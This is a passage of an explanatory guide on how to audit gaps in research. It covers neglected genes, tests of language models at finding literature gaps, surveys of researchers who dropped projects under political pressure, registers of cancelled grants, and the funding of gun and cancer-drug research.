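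Better evidence comes from testing which features of a gene predict how much attention it gets. Stoeger and colleagues trained a model to predict the number of publications on each gene from 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as the gene's length and how much of its protein cells contain. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual numbers, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Using just 15 of the features worked nearly as well. Adding the number of publications on related genes in animals and other organisms raised the correlation to 0.87.

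Many of the 15 features affect how easy a gene was to study with older methods, and early discoveries shaped later work. Genes that researchers had reported by 1991 made up 16% of all genes but 49% of the literature in 2015. Funding follows a similar pattern. A version of the model predicted NIH funding per gene with a correlation of 0.70. Adding more than 3,000 features on known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and those features alone gave 0.43. Some of the 15 features, such as a gene's sensitivity to mutation, may themselves be signs of importance, so the model doesn't fully separate how easy a gene is to study from how important it is. But if disease guided the funding, adding the disease features should have improved the prediction more.

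Many of the neglected genes seem feasible to study. Stoeger and colleagues found that 83% of the genes without a full publication already had some experimental data that a researcher could start from, and 25% had at least three kinds. C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, yet nobody had followed it up until shortly before the study.

Two later studies suggest where in the research process genes get neglected. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* looked at experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. Little-studied genes often appear among the significant results, but researchers leave them out when they summarise and write up the findings, and later studies don't pick them up. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* likewise found that, early in the pandemic, researchers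 tended to ignore genes that genome-wide data had linked to COVID-19 unless those genes were already well studied. That study could not yet determine how important each gene was to the disease, so some of the neglect may have been harmless.

An auditor can also narrow the catalogue to objects that somebody has reason to care about. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* uses a gene's activity in the brain as a measure of its likely importance there, and looks for highly active genes with almost no literature on them. It calls the set of such genes an "ignorome".

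A catalogue can itself be incomplete. The one that Stoeger and colleagues used covers only genes that code for proteins, although cells also use RNA directly to control other genes, a process that biologists long overlooked. Most questions in social science have no such catalogue. For example, nobody can list every way a policy might harm people.

### Language models as gap finders

Language models can analyze meaning, so they might find gaps that word counts miss. Recent tests cover several tasks, from copying out the gaps that authors acknowledge to judging whether anyone has studied a given question. High accuracy on one task does not guarantee high accuracy on another.

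Language models are good at finding gaps that authors state. *GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 286 paragraphs from biodiversity assessments, in which annotators had marked 657 statements of missing knowledge. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, found 86% of the statements, and 81% of what it returned was correct. A program counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the marked statement. On COVID-19 papers, where authors often implied a gap without using words like "unknown", the best model, GPT-5, scored only 64%.

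Salem and colleagues also tested whether models could infer gaps that a text leaves unstated. They removed the closing statements about future research from 212 biomedical paragraphs and asked models to work out what was missing. GPT-5 succeeded on 84%. The scoring was generous, because a model could offer several answers and needed only one to match, as judged by another language model.

In a pilot with whole papers, 18 authors assessed the gaps that GPT-4o, an older model, had found in their own articles. 83% agreed that the gaps were factually true. If that means 15 of the 18, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 96%. Only 56% of the responses expressed full agreement that the questions were still open. A model can't determine from one paper whether someone has since answered the question.

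*SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) looks for gaps across many papers. The system uses a small language model to extract statements such as "this method assumes X" or "this method fails under Y", links them in a network, and searches it for patterns. One pattern is a method that depends on an assumption in one paper and fails in another where the assumption doesn't hold. Another is a limitation that several papers mention and none addresses. This improves on counting pairs of terms, because the link between two ideas represents a specific relationship. From 1,250 papers in five areas of machine learning, the system produced 39 gaps that passed its own checks and grouped the resulting research problems into 15 families.

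Nobody has shown that the 39 gaps are real. Gharat and Komiyama had five other language models rate how well the system formulated its research problems, but this doesn't test whether the gaps exist. The system calls a gap new if nothing in its own set of papers fills it, so it would miss an answer in a paper outside the set. The models' ratings may also be unreliable. *LitReview Arena (2026)* compared such judges with human experts and found that the models were adequate at judging how well a review covers the literature but poor at judging its suggestions for research, unless they were first given examples of expert judgements.

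An auditor who already has a question in mind needs a model that can determine whether anyone has studied it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested this with 40 questions from papers that a conference had just accepted, too recent to be in the models' training data. The models could search earlier papers but not the one that answered the question. When asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied. When asked in the ordinary way whether a question had already been studied, it clearly identified the question as open in only 8% of its answers. In most of the others, it described related work as having already answered much of the question.

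Because all 40 questions were open, a model that always answered "unstudied" would have scored 100%. A fairer test mixes studied and unstudied questions. On such a set, the six leading models were right 89% to 99% of the time, with both kinds of question weighted equally. Two other language models classified the ordinary conversational answers and agreed with each other on 87% of them. An auditor should therefore ask for a yes or no with a probability rather than rely on the impression a conversational answer gives.

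The opposite error, calling a studied question unstudied, is more worrying. Zyskind gave Astra 40 studied questions along with some related papers. Astra judged every question correctly when the paper with the answer was among them. Without that paper, Astra called 32% of the questions unstudied, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 called 45% unstudied. Both models would probably have done worse on obscure research, because models can sometimes recall a well-known paper from training when it is missing from the list.

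Searches often miss relevant papers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tools on research about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier review had identified 102 articles that use the term. The best tool found 42 of them, and all five together found 57. After the researchers logged in to a university library, one tool went from 42 articles to 82 and another from 15 to 79. If a benchmark had predicted 102 articles, an auditor using that second tool without the login would have reported a ratio of 0.15, even though the topic had exactly its expected share. The tools also missed older articles more often, finding 78% of those from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

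Together, the two results suggest how many false gaps an automated search might produce. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 candidate questions, of which 50 are unstudied, and the search finds a paper that answers the question for half of the other 950. At Astra's error rates, the model would flag about 48 of the unstudied questions and about 152 studied ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged gaps would be false. A better search would help more than a better model, and a person should still look for a paper that answers the question before accepting any gap.

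Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three tools all 102 articles and asked them to propose future research. Two experts scored the answers without knowing which tool had written them. The tools based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 proposed gaps close to those in the published review, such as studying plumes that produce no storms. Google's NotebookLM only repeated gaps that authors had already stated. All three also proposed topics much broader than the Spanish plume. The result is encouraging but rests on one answer from each tool. The review had also been public for more than a year, so the models may have learned its recommendations in training. One of the two experts was the review's lead author.

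None of these tests measures how many of the real gaps in a literature a model finds. A researcher could measure this by deleting every paper on some topics from a well-studied field and asking the model to list what is missing. The model's recall is the share of deleted topics that it lists, and a false alarm is any listed question that the remaining papers answer. The deleted papers would have to be newer than the model's training data, so that the model could not list their topics from memory.

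## Asking researchers which projects they dropped

A project that a researcher drops before writing a proposal never appears in a grant database, a journal, a trial registry or even a funder's file of rejected proposals. Often only the researcher and a few colleagues know about the idea, so an auditor has to ask them. Frickel and colleagues point out that many such private decisions can change what a field studies even when its funding hardly changes.

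### Interviews about forbidden research

Joanna Kempner's interviews, one of the four studies that Frickel and colleagues drew on, grew out of a planned survey of how often scientists avoid sensitive subjects. In ten pilot interviews, few researchers could easily recall deciding against a line of research. Kempner and her two colleagues therefore switched to interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, in which she could explain the questions and follow up on the answers (Kempner, Perlis and Merz, *Forbidden Knowledge*, 2005).

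They drew names at random from top-ranked American departments in fields where controversy seemed likely, such as microbiology, neuroscience and sociology, and from researchers with NIH grants on addiction. They approached 95 people and interviewed 41. A longer article on the same interviews, by Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), describes the order of the questions. Kempner first asked for a prominent example of forbidden knowledge in the researcher's field, meaning knowledge too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce. She then asked what the researcher and their colleagues had avoided.

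Nearly half of the researchers felt constrained by formal controls such as government regulations, but informal limits affected them more. Several worked on mice or yeast instead of dogs because they feared animal rights groups. Addiction researchers avoided trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, although scientists in other countries run them. One researcher described a colleague who lost his state funding over such a study and left the field. Researchers usually learned where the limits were from stories like this or from attacks on their own work, which 42% reported.

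The interviews show how researchers come to drop a subject, but not how often they do. Kempner and her colleagues chose the fields to find a range of experiences. Starting with a famous controversy probably helped people remember, but it also steered them towards one kind of reason. Someone who had dropped four projects for lack of time and one out of fear would naturally talk about the project they dropped out of fear. Two people could also tell the same story about a colleague. Everyone in the sample had a position at a leading university or a recent NIH grant, so the interviews missed anyone a controversy had already driven out of research.

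### The researchers on a congressional list

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) studies a dispute for which there was a complete list of the researchers involved. In July 2003, the Republican congressman Patrick Toomey proposed withdrawing the funding of five NIH grants, four of them on sexual behaviour. His proposal failed by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the director of NIH to justify ten grants. A congressional staffer then sent him the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative lobbying group, later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and withdrew none.

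Kempner first interviewed 30 of the researchers to learn what to ask. In 2006, she sent an online survey to all 162 people named in the dispute, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said they now removed sensitive words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. Another 17% had dropped a study or decided not to renew one, and 7% had reframed their research. Four people had changed jobs or moved abroad because of the dispute, including one who left academic research.

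Some of the dropped studies had got quite far. One researcher put off revising a proposal about men who have sex with men after NIH's reviewers had commented on it. Researchers can also leave a question unstudied by reframing a study. One researcher gave up studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to sexual health in married heterosexual couples. A database would include the new project, and a broad category such as "sexual health" would show no loss.

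Kempner counted a change only if the researcher attributed it to the dispute, but she acknowledges that this doesn't prove the dispute caused it. Respondents were describing events from two or three years earlier, and they had won and lost other grants since. The survey had no comparison group, such as researchers on similar subjects who weren't on the list. Scientists also routinely tailor proposals to funders. Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* gives the example of presenting genomics work as disease research.

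The two sides also disagree about what NIH did. Its acting director, Raynard Kington, told Scientific American that support for research on AIDS, sex and drugs had not changed and that NIH had not encouraged researchers to change their wording. Researchers told Kempner that NIH project officers often recommended doing so. Both may be right if individual officers gave advice that was never official policy.

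### Relabelled research looks absent

Changes in wording are a serious problem for an auditor, although most of the researchers who made them regarded them as cosmetic. One told Kempner, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". A search for "sex workers" would miss that project, and Kempner concluded that keyword searches could no longer easily show whether NIH was funding less research on sexuality.

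The error can be larger than the real loss. Suppose researchers have 100 projects on a subject, drop 17, and remove the obvious words from 51% of the other 83. A keyword search then finds about 41 projects, so the auditor reports a fall of 59% when the true fall is 17%. A survey can help correct this. If 49% of researchers say they kept the words, the recall of the search is about 0.49, and dividing 41 by 0.49 gives an estimate of about 83 projects. The correction assumes that the people who replied are typical and that the share of projects with changed wording is the same as the share of researchers who changed their wording.

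Relabelling is common again in the United States. NPR's *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved* (2026) quotes Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at NIH's genome institute until the end of 2025. She says a new system flagged grants with disfavoured words, and about half of the awards being issued needed new language in the title, aims, abstract or other public text. NPR also reports that funding for research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities fell by 29% between 2024 and 2025. Cancelled grants probably explain much of this, but if the figure comes from NIH's own text-based categories, some of the fall may be due to changed wording.

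Researchers also reword proposals on uncontroversial subjects. Boris Tezak, a biologist at Wesleyan University, studies how temperature determines the sex of reptiles. According to The Wesleyan Argus' *Trump Administration Continues to Delay “DEI” Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026), he has had to reword his grant proposals, which naturally include the terms "sex" and "climate change".

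An auditor can ask researchers which words they replaced and run the search again with the substitutes. But publishing them would be unwise, because anyone who wanted to find and cancel the projects could use them too.

### Researchers who do not reply

Half of the people on Kempner's list didn't answer, and nobody knows what they did. But because she knew how many there were, we can calculate the lowest and highest possible shares. Let N be the number of people on the list, n the number who replied and y the number who said they had dropped a study:

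lowest share = y / N

highest share = (y + N − n) / N

The share is lowest if none of the people who didn't reply had dropped a study, and highest if all of them had. 17% of 82 is about 14 people, so the share is between 14/162, or 9%, and (14 + 80)/162, or 58%. The range for removing words is 26% to 75%.

These bounds are wide, but the lower ones are informative. About 14 researchers said they had dropped studies after a dispute in which nobody lost a grant, and that number doesn't depend on those who didn't reply. At least a quarter of everyone named had removed words from applications, if those who replied answered truthfully.

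Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the 80 others. The share for the whole list is 13% if they dropped studies half as often as the people who replied, and about 26% if they did so twice as often. Kempner found signs of bias in both directions. Three people declined because they feared somebody might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic about the study.

*The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, a 2026 survey report by the research group Ithaka S+R, reports that 20% of respondents had avoided certain research topics in the past five years because of changes in state law or policy. The share was 29% in the 21 states with laws or policies that limit how universities teach subjects such as race and gender.

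Ithaka S+R sent the survey to 225,663 email addresses between September and November 2025. The response rate was 2.98%, and 4,003 complete and partial responses remained after cleaning. Twenty percent of these respondents, about 800 people, said they had avoided a topic. The share for the whole mailing list could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99%, depending on how everyone else would have answered. With about 4,000 responses the random error is small, but the result could still be biased if people who were angry or worried were much more likely to reply.

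Another question in the survey suggests that this happened. Eight percent of respondents said they had a federal grant cancelled in 2025. If the same were true of the whole mailing list, about 18,000 people would have lost a grant. Ithaka S+R, citing figures from *Nature*, reports that NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants nationwide. The comparison is rough because other agencies cancelled grants too and some grants have several investigators. But people with cancelled grants were probably more likely to reply, and they may also have been more likely to avoid topics.

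Comparing groups within the survey is more useful, as long as the bias is similar in each group. If half of the respondents worked in the 21 states, the share elsewhere must have been about 11% to give 20% overall. Some of those people may have moved or had other state laws in mind, but the 11% probably also reflects general unease about politics. The difference of 18 percentage points would then be a better estimate of the laws' effect than the 29%, though the states also differ in other ways.

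The answers also differ between disciplines in a way that makes sense and that random answers would not produce. Compared with social scientists, education researchers had 2.2 times the odds of having avoided a topic, and mathematicians had 0.37 times the odds, after adjusting for race and gender.

The survey could not have shown how many studies were missing, even if everyone had responded. Respondents ticked a statement that they had "avoided pursuing certain topics", which could mean abandoning a ten-year programme or leaving one question out of an interview. The survey had no questions about how many projects they had given up or whether anyone else had done the work.

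### Registers of cancelled and stopped projects

An auditor doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory to find out that an awarded grant ended early. But funders may not count these grants themselves. In *Wanted*, an older article in The Scientist, a reporter asked NIH how many grants it had terminated and learned that the agency had no overall figures.

In 2025, a small group of scientists and other volunteers set up Grant Witness, a register of research grants that the Trump administration has cancelled or frozen. The group combines reports from the affected researchers with federal spending databases, official lists and news stories. It publishes each grant's serial number so that readers can check the entry, which matters because the group is not neutral. Physics Today reports that one founder, Scott Delaney, lost his own grants when the administration cancelled NIH funding to Harvard. The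 official lists have errors. According to Grant Witness, a list that NSF released in May 2025 included more than 90 grants terminated after they had already ended.

The totals depend on the date and on how reinstated grants are treated. In June 2025, the register listed 2,548 terminated NIH grants, of which only 80 had been reinstated, and put the loss at more than $3.2 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The toll of NIH funding cuts*. Grant Witness' *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026* (2026) put the loss at $518 million, excluding reinstated grants. Using government data, the Congressional Research Service (2026) counted 1,392 terminated NIH awards with $539 million unspent in April. The two recent amounts are close, though both rely partly on the same federal records. The June figure may measure something slightly different, but many grants were clearly reinstated after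 June.

A study may not be completed even if its grant is reinstated. NPR reports that some scientists had to scrap time-sensitive experiments or close their laboratories even though courts later restored funding. An auditor can therefore use the number of grants still terminated as a low estimate of damaged projects and the number ever disrupted as a high estimate. Adding up the weekly terminations would count some grants more than once because, as Grant Witness' *Methods* explains, some have been terminated and reinstated several times.

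The register must also include only research. The Associated Press's *Trump administration has cut or frozen $177 billion in grants* (2026) describes a newer tracker from Grant Witness and a pro-democracy group, but the tracker's total includes money for nutrition and disaster relief.

Registers provide weaker evidence of why a project ended. Grant Witness marks grants whose public descriptions contain words that the administration reportedly looked for, but doesn't know whether officials used those words to choose which grants to end. Some matches are accidental, such as "trans" in "transcription". Internal documents are better evidence. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* quotes a May 2025 message from an official of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, saying that the White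 House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants that should be terminated". The grants on that list evidently ended because of their subject.

Projects can also stop because researchers lose access to data. In February 2023, Twitter, now called X, announced that it would end free access to the tool many academics used to collect tweets. Nieman Lab reports that the new large-scale plans cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month. It also reports that researchers listed more than 250 projects at risk in a questionnaire from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends independent studies of technology. That September, the coalition surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers. More than 100 studies had been cancelled, suspended or changed, according to Silicon UK's *Study*.

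The 100 studies are evidence of real disruption, but we can't calculate a rate from them. As the Columbia Journalism Review points out, the coalition surveyed researchers affected by the new policies, so it did not sample everyone who studied the platform. The total also combines cancelled studies, which may leave a question unstudied, with studies that moved to another platform and may still answer it. We also can't subtract 100 from the earlier 250 to find out how many projects survived, because the two lists came from different questionnaires and the earlier one was a forecast.

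Legal risk was an obstacle as well as price. Sheila Dang of Reuters reports that 104 of the 167 researchers were worried about legal action over their data or findings. In July 2023, X had sued one organisation that studied it. Researchers who study commercial AI systems can face similar access limits and legal risks.

### A questionnaire for finding dropped projects

Registers miss everything that ended before a grant or a data request, so an auditor still needs to ask researchers. A short questionnaire can avoid several of the problems in the earlier surveys:

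1. In the past three years, how many research projects did you seriously consider and then drop? Count a project if you discussed it with a colleague or wrote anything down about it.
2. Think of the last one. What question would it have answered, and when did you drop it?
3. How far did it get: an idea, a discussion with others, a draft proposal, a submitted proposal, a funded project, or finished but unpublished results?
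4. Why did you drop it? Tick every reason that applies and mark the main one.
5. Has anyone else taken it up since? If so, who?
6. Have you changed the wording of a title or abstract to avoid objections to the subject? If so, which words did you replace, and with what?
7. Have you ever considered studying the following question? If so, please answer items 3 to 5 for that project.

The auditor's own question comes last so that it doesn't influence the earlier answers. Asking about the most recently dropped project, rather than any dropped project, makes recall easier and stops people from picking the most dramatic story. But each person then describes only one project, whether they dropped one or ten. To estimate the reasons for all dropped projects, the auditor should weight each answer by the number given in item 1.

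The list of reasons for item 4 should include ordinary ones, in random order:

| Kind of reason | Options |
|---|---|
| Scientific | Someone had already answered the question; the method would not work; another project looked better |
| Personal | No time; a collaborator left; a change of job |
| Resources | No funder for the subject; no access to data; too expensive |
| Ethical | Risk to participants, animals or the public |
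| Pressure | Fear of a political or public reaction; legal risk; advice from an employer or funder; expected hostility from colleagues |

Without the first two rows, every dropped project would look like a sign of a problem. "No funder for the subject" needs a follow-up question, because some researchers will have assumed this without asking a funder.

The questionnaire should go to a complete list of people who could have done the research, such as everyone who published on neighbouring subjects in the past ten years, including those who have since left the field. A register of cancelled grants can supply more names. A short list with persistent reminders is better than a huge mailing, because a low response rate leaves a wide range of possible results. If 150 of 200 people reply, the highest and lowest possible values for the share of the list giving a particular answer are 25 percentage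 points apart. For Ithaka S+R's mailing list, they are 98 points apart.

**Confidentiality.** Fear can keep the most affected people from replying. In Kempner's first study, one researcher refused to talk until she proved that she worked for a university and not for an animal rights group. Promising to keep names secret may not be enough if a court can demand the data. For a yes-or-no question, the auditor can ask people to roll a die in private, answer yes if it shows a six, and otherwise answer truthfully. If p is the true share,

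share of yes answers = 1/6 + (5/6) × p

When 30% answer yes, p is 16%. A yes from any one person proves little, because the die may have produced it. The die also makes the estimate less precise, raising the margin of error with 82 replies from about 8 percentage points to about 12.

Two collaborators may report the same dropped project, so the auditor has to match reports by research question, date and institution before counting them. These details can also identify people, so someone outside the audit could do the matching and then delete the details.

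The stage a dropped project reached determines how much of a gap it can explain. Suppose a benchmark predicts 20 projects on a question and a search finds 5, leaving 15 missing. Everyone on the list replies, and they report 18 dropped projects. Three are duplicates and other researchers took up three more, which leaves 12. If all 12 had funding, they account for most of the gap. But if they were only ideas, many would have failed anyway. At the success rate of about one in five that Kington gave for NIH in 2008, 12 proposals would have led to two or three projects, and the other 12 or 13 missing projects would need a different explanation.

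## Testing why a gap exists

The remedy for missing research depends on why it is missing. More money helps when researchers want to do the work and can't afford it, but it is wasted when nobody has a method that works. Seven explanations cover most gaps, and each predicts something that the others do not:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| No workable method | People have tried and failed, and research takes off when a new instrument or data source appears, even without new funding |
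| Low expected value | Funders with very different aims all rank the question low, and so do the people affected once they know what an answer could change |
| Danger | Laws or ethics boards forbid the work, while safer versions of the same question attract research |
| Work done elsewhere or in secret | Patents, products or leaked documents contain knowledge that published research can't account for |
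| Slow spread of ideas | The gap is recent and shrinks every year without new money |
| Lack of trained people | New money attracts few good applications until newcomers have finished training |
| Funders' interests | Funders who would lose from an answer avoid the question, while funders with similar expertise and nothing to lose support it |

Several explanations for a gap can be true at once. Research on alternatives to chlorine, for example, lacked both money and trained chemists. One explanation can also lead to another, because researchers leave a field that has no funding and take their skills with them. An auditor therefore needs evidence that can distinguish between the explanations, and a sudden policy change is a good place to look for it.

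### Gun research after 1996

*Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* explains that the Dickey Amendment, a clause Congress added to a 1996 spending bill, barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its funds "to advocate or promote gun control". It did not ban research, but people interpreted it as a ban, and Congress also cut CDC's budget by exactly the amount that had gone to research on gun injuries. By 2011 Congress had extended similar language to the National Institutes of Health. If this pressure caused the shortage of gun research, the research should have fallen behind after 1996 and recovered when the money came back. If a lack of workable methods caused it, the research should not have changed at either point.

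The best-known figure for the fall is 64%. It comes from a study in JAMA Internal Medicine by Ted Alcorn, who worked for Everytown for Gun Safety, an advocacy group that also supported the study. As Alcorn (2016) explains in the interview *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period*, the share of all scientific research devoted to gun violence fell by 64%. The number of articles about gun violence stayed roughly level from 1999 to 2012 while the rest of science grew. Moms Demand Action's *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016), the advocates' press release, wrongly says that the number of articles fell by 64%.

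Everytown's role is a reason to look for an independent check. Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, provide one. They searched Web of Science for American gun research in the clinical, life and social sciences, calculated its share of all publications in those fields, and used a regression to find the years in which the trend changed:

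| Period | Change in share per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | +17.8% | 11.1% to 24.8% |
| 1996–2002 | +3.0% | −7.6% to 14.6% |
| 2002–2011 | −8.4% | −12.8% to −3.7% |
| 2011–2018 | +20.4% | 15.1% to 26.1% |

Compounding these rates gives a fall of 54% between 2002 and 2011, but only about 38% between 1998 and 2012, the period of Alcorn's decline. The independent study therefore confirms the decline Alcorn found, but not its size of 64%.

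The timing fits the restriction only in part. Growth stopped in 1996, too early for lost grants to have affected the journals, since papers appear years after the grants that fund them. The decline from 2002 fits better, and Chien and colleagues attribute it to this delay and to the restriction's cumulative effect. But American gun homicides also fell sharply in the later 1990s, which may have made the subject seem less urgent. From 2011 to 2018 the share more than tripled, although the restriction was still in force and Congress had just extended it to NIH. Alcorn dates the recovery to 2013 and 2014, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. Federal money was still scarce in those years. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* reports that NIH funded three studies explicitly about gun injuries after the shooting, and that the Justice Department's research agency awarded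 nearly $2 million in 2014.

The recovery rules out the idea that nobody knew how to study guns. It also suggests that researchers respond to both public attention and grants.

The cut also seems too small to explain most of the shortfall. CDC had been spending about $2.6 million a year on gun research. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, cites an estimate that funding at the level of other public health problems would exceed $100 million a year. Restoring the lost money would have closed less than 3% of the shortfall. The restriction can explain most of it only if funding would otherwise have grown about fortyfold. Much of the shortfall probably has another cause, such as weak support for injury research in general (falls are even further below their expected funding).

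A comparison group would make the test stronger. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, used one, comparing research on guns and young people with research on other leading causes of death. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect = (gun papers after / gun papers before) / (other papers after / other papers before)

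If gun papers stay at 100 a year while papers on the other causes rise from 100 to 200, the effect is 0.5, meaning gun papers are at half the number expected if they had kept pace. This comparison removes the influence of factors that affect all the subjects equally, such as the growth of journals, but not of factors specific to guns, such as the fall in homicides.

Changes in wording could also have exaggerated the decline. Chien and colleagues kept only papers with one of their keywords in the title. If researchers took words like "gun" out of their titles after 1996, much as many sex researchers changed their wording after the congressional list of 2003, the count would fall even if the research continued. The Trace reports that before 2020 the federal government mainly funded studies of broader problems, such as suicide or alcoholism, that might include guns incidentally. Searching abstracts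 and methods sections for gun data would show how many papers the title search missed.

### What followed the money in 2020

In 2020, Congress set aside money specifically for gun research for the first time since the restriction. Yale Daily News' *Study shows impact of federal funding on gun violence research* reports that CDC and NIH funding rose from $30 million in 2017–2019 to about $150 million in 2020–2022. HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding* reports that registered clinical trials on the subject increased by 90% and publications by 86% between the same two periods.

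The increase in publications is weak evidence that the money worked. Gun research had already been growing by 20% a year relative to the rest of science. Three more years at that rate would have raised its share by about 75%, and the number of papers by more, since science as a whole was growing too. Many of the papers from 2020 to 2022 must have come from work that began before the new grants. The increase in trials is better evidence because investigators usually register a trial near its start. But gun deaths also rose sharply in 2020, which may have attracted both the money and the researchers.

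ABC 17 News' *As guns rise to leading cause of death among US children* reports that about half of the new work had no funding. Megan Ranney, one of the study's authors, told HealthDay that federal money is "a motivator and legitimator". On her account, a grant programme also draws in people who never get a grant, because it makes the subject respectable. This effect would be hard to distinguish from a general rise in interest unless researchers said in interviews what had changed their minds.

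The episode also shows how one cause of a gap can lead to another. Alcorn found only about a dozen researchers actively publishing on guns in any year, and their number had not risen much even when publications recovered. Fifteen years of scarce funding may have left the field short of researchers, which a new budget can't fix immediately.

### Comparing funders with different interests

If a question has no workable method, we would expect every funder to avoid it, so when only some do, their interests or missions are a likelier reason.

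Gun research allows this comparison too, because the restriction never applied to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. In *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) sorted federally funded papers by subject. Suicide was a subject of 57% of the papers supported by health agencies but only 4 of the 60 supported by the justice institute. Community violence was a subject of 61% and 65%, respectively. Suicides are more than half of American gun deaths, so rarity can't explain why the justice institute neglects them, and the health agencies' papers show that the research is possible. The gap is consistent with the institute's job, which is to study crime.

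This suggests a sharper test of whether the 1996 restriction was the main cause of the decline. If it was, papers on gun suicide should have fallen further than papers on gun crime, because only the health agencies supported much work on suicide. The figures by discipline are a rough substitute for that comparison, and they don't support the restriction as the main cause. Gun research lost about 5% of its share per year in the life sciences from 1998 to 2012, but nearly 10% per year in the social sciences from 2001 to 2011. Chien and colleagues consider this consistent with the restriction because health agencies fund some social science, but a cut in health funding should hit the life sciences at least as hard.

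Companies have a more direct interest in the answers. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of how industry influences the choice of research questions. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour research on products and activities they can sell. According to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), for instance, food companies typically fund research on single nutrients rather than whole diets because they can then market products containing the nutrient as healthy.

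A difference in topics doesn't show that the sponsor caused it, because a scientist who already works on drugs will naturally approach a drug company. The seven studies of internal documents in the review give better evidence of motive. They describe how tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies built research agendas to support their policy positions and protect themselves from lawsuits. But such documents often become public through lawsuits, so they may come from the worst cases. The other ten studies relied on surveys and interviews with researchers. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* objects that people may not notice what has influenced them, and reports that studies disagree on whether industry ties have skewed academic research at all.

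Comparing industry's research choices with those of public funders requires figures for both. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study in which 40% of food companies' projects concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. The emphasis on exercise may be an attempt to shift the blame for obesity, but the percentages don't show what public funders would have chosen. Only two of the companies examined, Coca-Cola and Mars's cocoa research centre, had disclosed enough detail to analyse.

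The earlier comparison of British trials with patients' priorities includes both commercial and non-commercial trials. For education, therapies, exercise and similar treatments, the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.04 in commercial trials and 0.54 in non-commercial ones. Both ratios use the same benchmark, so dividing one by the other cancels any error in it. Companies gave these treatments about a thirteenth of the attention that other sponsors did. Companies' interests can explain that difference, but they don't directly explain why the non-commercial ratio is also well below 1.

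Interests and convenience often favor the same research. *Beyond supplements and surrogates* considers why research on diet in men with early prostate cancer has concentrated on supplements. Companies can patent and sell a supplement, but supplement trials are also easier to run, because a placebo can look identical and a blood marker gives a quick result. A trial of a whole diet takes years, and participants stray from the diet. Convenience is the better explanation if public funders also prefer supplements, while commercial interest is the better explanation if they prefer whole diets.

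Different funders may also divide the work sensibly. If a company leaves prevention research to the government, its own portfolio has a gap but the combined portfolio does not. The auditor should therefore add up the research from all funders before deciding that a question is neglected.

### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

Commercial interest is easiest to test as a cause of a gap when something changes a company's payoff but not the science. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found such a case in cancer drugs.

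A drug company usually files for a patent when it discovers a compound, and the patent lasts twenty years from then. Regulators generally require proof that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes far more time when patients already live long. One trial in advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while another in early prostate cancer took 18. If testing began on the day of the patent, the first drug would have 17 years of protected sales and the second would have 2. Companies may also care too little about distant profits for reasons unrelated to patents. In the model, research goes missing when

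EML × π < c < ETL × v

Here c is the cost of bringing the drug to market, π is the company's yearly profit under patent, and v is the drug's yearly value to society. EML is the expected number of years under patent and ETL is the expected number of years in which the drug is useful, both with later years given less weight. The drug is worth developing for its value to society, but the company would lose money on it.

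Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, and whose five-year survival rate was about 10%. Just over 6,000 were for patients with localised cancer, whose rate was about 70%. About 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. On average, each 10-percentage-point rise in the survival rate went with 8.7% fewer trials.

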